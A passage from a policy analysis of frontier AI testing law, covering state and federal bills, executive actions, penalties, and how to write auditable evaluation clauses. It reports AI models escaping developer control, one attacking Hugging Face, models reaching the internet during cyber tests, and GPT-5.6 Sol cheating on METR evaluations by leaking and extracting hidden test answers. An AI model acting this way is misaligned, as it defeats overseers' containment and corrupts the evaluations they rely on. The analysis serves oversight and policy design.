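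The idea behind SB 813 owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who has long argued for what she calls regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to find the best ways to achieve it. A private verifier can hire specialists at salaries that a state agency cannot pay, and can replace a saturated test within weeks. The government needs to be able to recognise a good verifier, but it does not need to know how to test a frontier model itself. This addresses much of the difficulty that Schuett and colleagues saw in letting governments specify evaluations.

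Critics object that developers may choose the most lenient verifier. A verifier that fails a model may lose the client, and one known for easy approval will attract more clients, so competition would weaken the tests. The objection arose from early versions of SB 813, which would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified them. Such protection makes a certificate more valuable, which gives developers more reason to seek a lenient verifier.

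*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides direct evidence of this from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

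The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model, whose score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities. But AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR depends on developers for access to their models even when it takes no fee.

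Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 intended to meet this objection. He had commissioned them after the summer's escapes, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models throughout training and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers itself instead of letting developers choose them.

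This division of labour would fix the main weakness of SB 53, because developers would no longer write their own standards, but it would give some discretion to the verifiers. If the state required proof that a model could not take over a defended network, one verifier might build a network with experienced human defenders, while another might add a few automatic alarms to an old simulation. Both could claim to have applied the standard. Having the state assign verifiers would stop a developer from choosing the second one, but the developer might still get it by chance, so the state would need to compare the verifiers' methods and sometimes repeat their tests.

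Revoking a verifier's licence may also be hard. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so losing one could leave developers waiting months for an assessment. Officials would therefore be under pressure to tolerate a mediocre verifier. Verifiers' own security also needs monitoring, as the error at Irregular showed.

The recommendations include a power to order a model's immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This power is faster than any remedy in the Delaware cases, but it is poorly suited to enforcing an evaluation duty, because a developer that skips its tests will usually have produced no compelling evidence of danger. ONR can withhold its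 consent from a nuclear operator without such evidence.

CalMatters also lists proposals related to testing that would require developers to report a critical incident within 48 hours, demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. None of these proposals is law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office. The praise in that article comes from the governor's press office, so it is weak evidence of how much resistance the bills will meet. Congress could also override state laws of this kind.

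### Fines and revenue

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 per cent for later violations. Those penalties would have applied only where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

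The table applies these limits to two hypothetical developers. The smaller has annual revenue of $500 million and a model that cost $100 million in computing power. The larger has annual revenue of $20 billion and a model that cost $1 billion.

| Law | Maximum for one violation | Share of the smaller developer's annual revenue | Share of the larger developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
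| RAISE Act, repeated violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | 10% of training compute cost | 2% | 0.5% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), repeated violation | 30% of training compute cost | 6% | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

The larger developer earns $1 million in less than half an hour. If a thorough evaluation would delay its release by a week, a fine of that size gives it no reason to wait. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the state might argue that each skipped test or day of non-compliance was a separate violation. Even a hundred violations would cost the larger developer half a per cent of its annual revenue.

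A finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt the company more than the fine, because customers could read the finding and a plaintiff could use it in a later lawsuit. This can happen only if the state brings cases, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported so far.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's one major action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight despite knowing the models were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He says OpenAI has admitted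 to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the claim were for negligence, pointing to other laboratories with the same problem would be a weak defence under *The T.J. Hooper*. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

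Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which seems to fall under SB 53, but several features of that law may explain why he chose other grounds. The policies may not be part of OpenAI's published framework. SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused either. The incident might still count if the model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the state would have to prove all of that.

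Under SB 53, the only remedy for breach of a framework is a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is also asking for any profits gained through the alleged misconduct and for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. The sum could be far larger, because California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person it deceived. Even so, the order would probably affect OpenAI's testing more than the money would.

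Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and other public material, plus a few dozen redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled him to the full safety protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't expressly give the Attorney General a right to see it.

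## United States federal review before release, and the bills in Congress

Congress could override the state laws, but it has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration kept one developer's models from the public and persuaded another to hold back a release, although no statute expressly set up a system for it to approve AI models.

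### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) published it three days later. He had called off a signing ceremony in May because he thought the text might cause the country to lose its lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical, but the final order made at least one important change. It cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

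The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review. They had to build a classified set of benchmarks for cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model could then let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

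The executive order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), which reprints the order, instead describes a review of up to a month before public release. The benchmarks are also narrow, so a model with mediocre hacking ability would not qualify for review even if it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

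The order imposes no duty on developers, who do not have to run tests or hand over results and face no penalty for staying out. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still considers the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reads it as an attempt to use voluntary participation to get much the same result as mandatory approval.

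### Export controls and a delayed launch

On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the controls forced Anthropic to remove both from public access. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

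Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes this administration, bases its account of the clearance on the Axios report. But it also quotes OpenAI's announcement of the restricted launch, so the government's request is not in serious doubt.

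### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, which is what a licensing authority does. Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they have good reason to agree to any government request. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also calls the June events a de facto licensing scheme.

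Some critics on the right share the concern. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Department of Defense labelled it a supply-chain risk.

The administration's order makes participation voluntary and disclaims any power to license. A developer may still cooperate because officials with classified knowledge of real attacks test its model, and because doing so avoids a quarrel with the government, a large customer.

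The launch of GPT-5.6 supports the critics better than the export controls do. OpenAI held back a finished model when the government asked and released it widely after the government agreed. British nuclear operators wait for ONR's consent in much the same way, although ONR has to rely on a written licence condition. The export controls show that the government can take a model off the market, but no public evidence shows that Commerce imposed them because Anthropic had refused a review. They also came about seven weeks before the agencies finished the voluntary framework, so they cannot have been a penalty for breaking it.

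OpenAI may have felt threatened anyway, and an unstated threat can still work. For at least one release, then, the system worked like a licence. But it lacked a publicly known requirement, which is the most important part of an evaluation duty. Only the government and OpenAI know what OpenAI had to show about GPT-5.6 in those 12 days.

### What an unpublished standard does

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

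The government has reason to keep the test tasks secret. If they leaked, developers could train their models on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But the government could still publish the kind of ability that makes a model "covered", the name of the official who decides, the deadline for a decision and what a developer can do to satisfy the reviewers.

A developer cannot prepare properly for a standard it has not seen. It might spend months testing whether its model can take over a corporate network, then learn in the final 30 days that the NSA is more worried about industrial control systems. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so companies already in the programme may know much more than newcomers. A developer might also test less thoroughly on its own if a strong result could only lengthen its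 wait.

Unequal treatment is hard to detect under a secret standard. Suppose two developers' models each complete 22 steps of a simulated attack, and officials clear one after 12 days but hold the other for 30. The longer delay may be due to weaker safeguards or to the president's annoyance with the developer. Neither outsiders nor the developer can tell which unless officials explain their decision. Mondaq points out that the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals have the same tool, while a rival bank has to wait.

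Developers would have trouble getting help from the courts. Courts normally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request to wait has none, so a developer that agrees to one has no decision to challenge. If a developer refuses and the government responds with export controls, the developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual statutory review.

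Federal law normally forbids an agency from holding people to a rule that it should have published but did not. This protection does not cover anyone who had actual and timely notice of the rule. Participating developers have presumably seen the framework, so the protection would help them least, even though the cases most likely to arise would involve them.

### Earlier proposals and the law on vague criteria

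Open licensing would need a statute, and people had proposed one well before 2026. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in 2023 that included licences for advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) worked out how such licences might apply to assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft, for example, could need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to release it.

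Smith wanted developers to rigorously evaluate their models throughout training, before release and afterwards, and he wanted someone to verify that they had. To get a deployment licence, a developer would also have to show that its model behaved safely and fix any problems the tests had revealed. He acknowledged that the science of evaluation was at an early stage. He also thought that speed might be the regulator's most important quality.

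US law lets Congress give a licensing agency quite vague instructions. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court accepted "public interest, convenience, or necessity" as the standard for radio licences. A law directing the Commerce Department to license models with "adequate" safety testing would probably survive a similar challenge to its vagueness.

The agency's decisions have to be more definite than that. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a woman who wanted to open a liquor store in Atlanta said the city had refused her a licence without giving a reason, though she met every stated requirement. A federal appeals court held that licensing officials must follow standards that applicants can find out. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two broadcasters because it had not warned them that a brief expletive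 or moment of nudity would break its rules. An AI regulator could therefore start with the word "adequate", but would need to publish rules or guidance explaining it before refusing a licence or imposing a fine.

A dispute about encryption is closer to AI. The government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption software. In 1999 an appeals panel treated source code as speech and ruled for him, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no prompt review in court. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding. The argument would be harder to make for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't read, but a developer facing secret export criteria would certainly try it.

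### The September accord

In late September, after the summer's escapes, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which he called "tremendous self-policing". By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Officials met the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, on 3 December, and the White House announced some dates. CNA (2026) gives them:

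| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

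The accord is easier to check than most voluntary promises because it sets dates. Anyone can ask Meta on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The standards are also "internal", so each company could write its own. Auditors might then have the same problem as those in Illinois, who check a developer against its own framework.

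The White House statement sets no penalty for missing a date. If a company told customers that it followed the accord and then did not, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. But the company could defend itself more easily if it had promised only to "aim" at something.

### A testing centre with $10 million

The federal government's AI testing body is a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The hypothetical developer used above to compare fines, with $20 billion in annual revenue, would take in $10 million in under five hours.

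CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs both. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, which prompted questions from Congress in August. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect the centre to be a harsh examiner, but it may also want one competent federal tester instead of several state ones.

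Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this would let politics influence the findings, while others think it might bring the centre more attention and money. The June order gives the NSA the final decision on which models are covered and Commerce only a consulting role, so the civilian centre's part in the review was already small.

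These limits matter for every bill that relies on Commerce. When a legislature sets a standard such as "adequate", it leaves the people who apply the standard to decide what it requires. A centre that cannot keep a director will struggle to write detailed guidance or to argue with a developer's engineers about elicitation.

### Four questions for the bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a new federal testing programme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on private verifiers that Commerce licenses. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. The table compares the three proposals with the June order.

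| | Who sets the tests | Who runs them | What counts as failure | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The NSA and other agencies, in secret | Federal agencies | Unpublished | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | The Department of Energy | Refusing to take part or to hand over material | The Act itself bars release until the developer complies |
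| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, using methods that Commerce approves | The verifiers, whom the largest developers hire | Breaching duties on frameworks, audits, access and reporting | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Not public | Developers, with reviews by registered outside evaluators | Not public | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, if catastrophe is near |

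The Risk Evaluation Act has the strictest participation requirement. A developer could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without joining the programme and supplying what the department asked for, including the model's weights. A developer that broke these rules would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department's tests would have to match or exceed the methods that people are likely to use to get round a model's safeguards, a requirement similar to the European code's rule on elicitation. The Act sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that performed very badly once it had received a report on the results. The sponsors intended the programme partly to collect evidence for a permanent system, so leaving out a pass mark was a deliberate choice, but a risky one if the permanent system never came.

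The FRONTIER Act would set developers' duties according to their revenue and AI spending. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it had done so. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and would have to report at least every six months.

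The bill deals with drift better than any state law. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how its benchmarks will keep pace with new models. Commerce must revoke the licence if technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete, so a verifier that kept running Cybench on models that solve every task would risk losing its licence.

A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers some reason to resist clients who want an easy assessment, but it might also make them list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. A developer could then ignore a serious warning among many trivial ones. The threat of a lawsuit would add little pressure on verifiers, since the bill makes them immune unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious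 physical injury.

### An "inadequate" finding

ARI objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and it makes the same complaint about the blueprints for federal legislation that OpenAI and the other leading developers have published. The claim about existing law is too broad, because Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as test for them. It is largely right about the American bills, although the FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring adequate practices.

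Suppose a developer receives its verifier's report on 1 March. The verifier has found the developer's protection against cyber misuse inadequate and recommends a better filter. By 15 March the developer must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do in response. It replies that it will study the recommendation. The verifier then has a week to give its opinion, and it says that studying the recommendation is not enough. By 31 March the developer must send Commerce a report that includes this opinion, and it must also publish a summary of the verifier's findings.

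The developer has now hired a verifier, given it access, answered on time and disclosed the result, which is everything the bill's penalty clause for verification covers. The clause does not penalise a developer for being inadequate or for rejecting the remedy, and the model stays on sale throughout. The published finding could still hurt the company, much as one under SB 53 could.

Commerce might close part of this gap through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which the bill requires it to write within 180 days. If these included thorough elicitation, a developer could not leave it out. However, Commerce would issue the requirements under one section, while the penalties for a bad framework apply to breaches of another, which does not expressly tell developers to meet the requirements. A court would probably read the two sections together, but a developer's lawyers would raise the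 point.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of "acceptable" is a bigger weakness. A model is acceptable if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This compares the whole benefit with the whole risk, whereas Hand's formula and the British test compare the cost of one more precaution with the risk it would remove. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion of benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would cut that loss to $1 billion. Hand's formula and the British test would both require the safeguard, since $1 million is far less than the $4 billion reduction in expected loss. Under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without it because the benefits already exceed the expected loss.

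A model could therefore go without cheap protection because it is very useful. The people who benefit may also not be the people harmed, and estimates of both the benefits and the harm would be little better than guesses.

The FRONTIER Act is clearly stronger than SB 53 in how it enforces a developer's own framework. SB 53 offers only a fine for a breach, while the federal bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, so a developer could have to run the tests it had skipped. The bill's fine is up to $1 million for each day, so the government would not have to argue about how to count violations. Developers would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, which would cover incidents that SB 53's definition leaves out.

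The first report might not arrive until about two years after enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier once the first suitable one is licensed, and the first report could take another six months. The bill's only fee on developers pays for a register of companies, so Congress would have to find the money for the rest elsewhere.

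### Who could stop a release

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set nearly the same threshold for stopping a model. Both require a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the danger must be close. The harm must come from a limited list of causes, chiefly weapons, cyber-attacks and models escaping control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much damage. The threshold might still have been met this summer, because both texts cover risk as well as harm already done.

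The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order without first going to court, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop anything. Under the Act, a provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could have a hearing within the department, where the government would have to show adequate evidence, but normally couldn't go to court until the Secretary made the order final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

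The FRONTIER Act's order is faster when a model is already attacking hospitals, though judges can act within hours in an emergency. Anthropic's version better protects a company that officials want to punish because they dislike it, since 45 days off the market could seriously harm a developer even if it won in the end. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this choice because it lost access to its market in June through export controls that didn't require a judge's approval, but that interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

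Both texts would also stop other parts of the government from using different powers to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act applies this limit even to the president, but only where the government acts largely because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official who wanted to repeat the June export controls could avoid this limit by saying that the danger was serious but not imminent, or that the concern was foreign espionage. The developer would then be in the same position as Anthropic was.

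A skipped test would not normally justify stopping a model under either text, and the same is true of California's proposed shutdown power. The Risk Evaluation Act handles this case better because it makes taking part in the tests a condition of release. ARI wants to go further. It wants the government to set the standards and every model to pass an evaluation before public release, with government testers running the evaluations until a trustworthy private market exists. That would in effect be a licensing system, and it would need a far stronger testing centre than CAISSI.

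### Where the bills stand

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The Risk Evaluation Act has not become law either, and Anthropic's text was still an early private draft in November.

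Any bill that has not become law expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). That will put Obernolte in the minority and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, in the majority. A new version may well keep the verifiers and add a duty to act on what they find.

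The hardest bargaining will probably be over state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing laws such as SB 53 would survive, and the Illinois audits would also be in doubt. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws that do not single out AI developers. ARI argues that Congress should override state law only if the federal standards are strong, and then only narrowly.

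A House majority will not be enough to pass a bill, because most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate. This autumn, a measure on the electricity costs of data centres passed the House 417–3 but stalled in the Senate on a 57–43 vote. The president could also veto any bill that resembled the licensing requirement his June order disclaimed. Until Congress passes a bill, federal review before release will depend on an unpublished framework and on developers' willingness to delay release when the government asks.

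## Writing an evaluation clause that can be checked

The European code describes how a developer should test in more detail than any of the American bills, but it leaves most of the quantities to the developer. For example, it requires "adequate" computing power, so an outsider cannot tell how many attempts to look for in the logs. A checkable clause has to specify at least ten things before testing starts. The table specifies them for a cyber evaluation, drawing partly on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the European code.

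| Term | A version that an outsider can check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The saved version going on sale, with the tools and filters that users will have | The developer tests an early version and sells a stronger one |
| Safeguards | One set of runs with safeguards on, another with them removed | A refusal looks like an inability |
| Threat | A criminal group attacking a defended company network | The developer tests an undefended network |
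| Elicitation | At least one person-week of work on tools and prompts, plus fine-tuning | A low score reflects lack of effort |
| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, or more if results are still improving | The model runs out of tokens before it succeeds |
| Scoring | A definition of success, with rules for cheating, crashes and refusals | The same run can count as a success or a failure |
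| Timing | Before release, and at fixed points during development | The model causes harm before anyone tests it |
| Evaluator | An outside body with no other business with the developer | The tester is afraid of losing a client |
| Access | The model's written reasoning, the logs and the developer's own results | The tester cannot tell why the model failed |
| Bad result | No release until the safeguards pass a repeat test | The developer reports the result and releases the model anyway |

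### Setting the numbers

The number of attempts limits how low testers can show a model's success rate to be. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 63 per cent after three attempts and 26 per cent after ten. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts. Low success rates matter because attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

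A fixed token budget will become outdated, so a rule for when to stop may work better. METR suggests in its template running the model until its performance levels off, or until the computing costs as much as a skilled person would charge for the task. For The Last Ones, 20 hours of work at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $3,000. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would buy 600 million tokens, six times the limit AISI used. If tokens become cheaper, the token budget rises without anyone amending the licence.

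Testing a model only shortly before release is too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. METR's template suggests lighter tests whenever effective training compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools.

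### One model, three results

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the scoring rule matters (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret marking tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

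| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. If a licence barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose the one its model passes.

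METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement was reasonable, but if a licence had allowed release only below a measured threshold, there would have been no reliable measurement to compare with the threshold.

The right scoring rule depends on the threat. If a test is meant to show whether a model can do honest software work, cheating should count as failure. In a cyber evaluation, finding a way into hidden files is close to the skill the testers are looking for, so there is a good case for counting it as success. A clause should specify the scoring rule for each test and require the developer to report the result under the alternative rules too. It should also specify the instructions given to the model, because METR thinks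 their wording can affect how often models cheat.

### What an audit can verify

Even when a clause is precise, someone has to check that the developer followed it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They also estimate costs, but stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

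| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the auditors' samples; sophisticated fraud |
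| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Suppose a developer promised ten attempts per task and made five. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model but largely accepts what the developer reports, and so could miss the shortfall. An AAL-2 auditor reads samples of the testing logs and repeats some of the developer's evaluations, and so would have a good chance of noticing it. A licence that relies on the developer's own tests therefore needs something close to AAL-2. If outside evaluators run the required tests themselves, a cheaper audit may be enough.

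Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

An accurate audit of one model can also mislead about the company, because a developer's main product may be well protected while a riskier internal model is not, as with the research model that attacked Hugging Face. If the developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit, the audit no longer describes the product, even though the model's parameters are unchanged. The licence should therefore state which changes invalidate an audit result.

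### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator with poor access may produce a reassuring result only because it could not examine the model properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three access levels (AL).

At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, so they can send requests to the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its answers and written reasoning. At AL2 they have grey-box access, so they can also fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigned to each token. Seeing those probabilities lets them estimate its abilities from fewer attempts. At AL3 they have white-box access to the model's internal calculations, which may reveal abilities that its answers do not show. Each level also gives evaluators more information about how the developer trained and tested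 the model.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the European code requires, AL2 matches its "state of the art", and AL3 exceeds that. They consider AL2 feasible for companies, but know of no outside evaluator that has tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators also often had too little time. Charnock and colleagues say even AL1 requires at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

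Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. A version without safeguards would help a criminal who stole it from the evaluator. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Testing can also go wrong. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations run with reduced safeguards. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests, while Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated.

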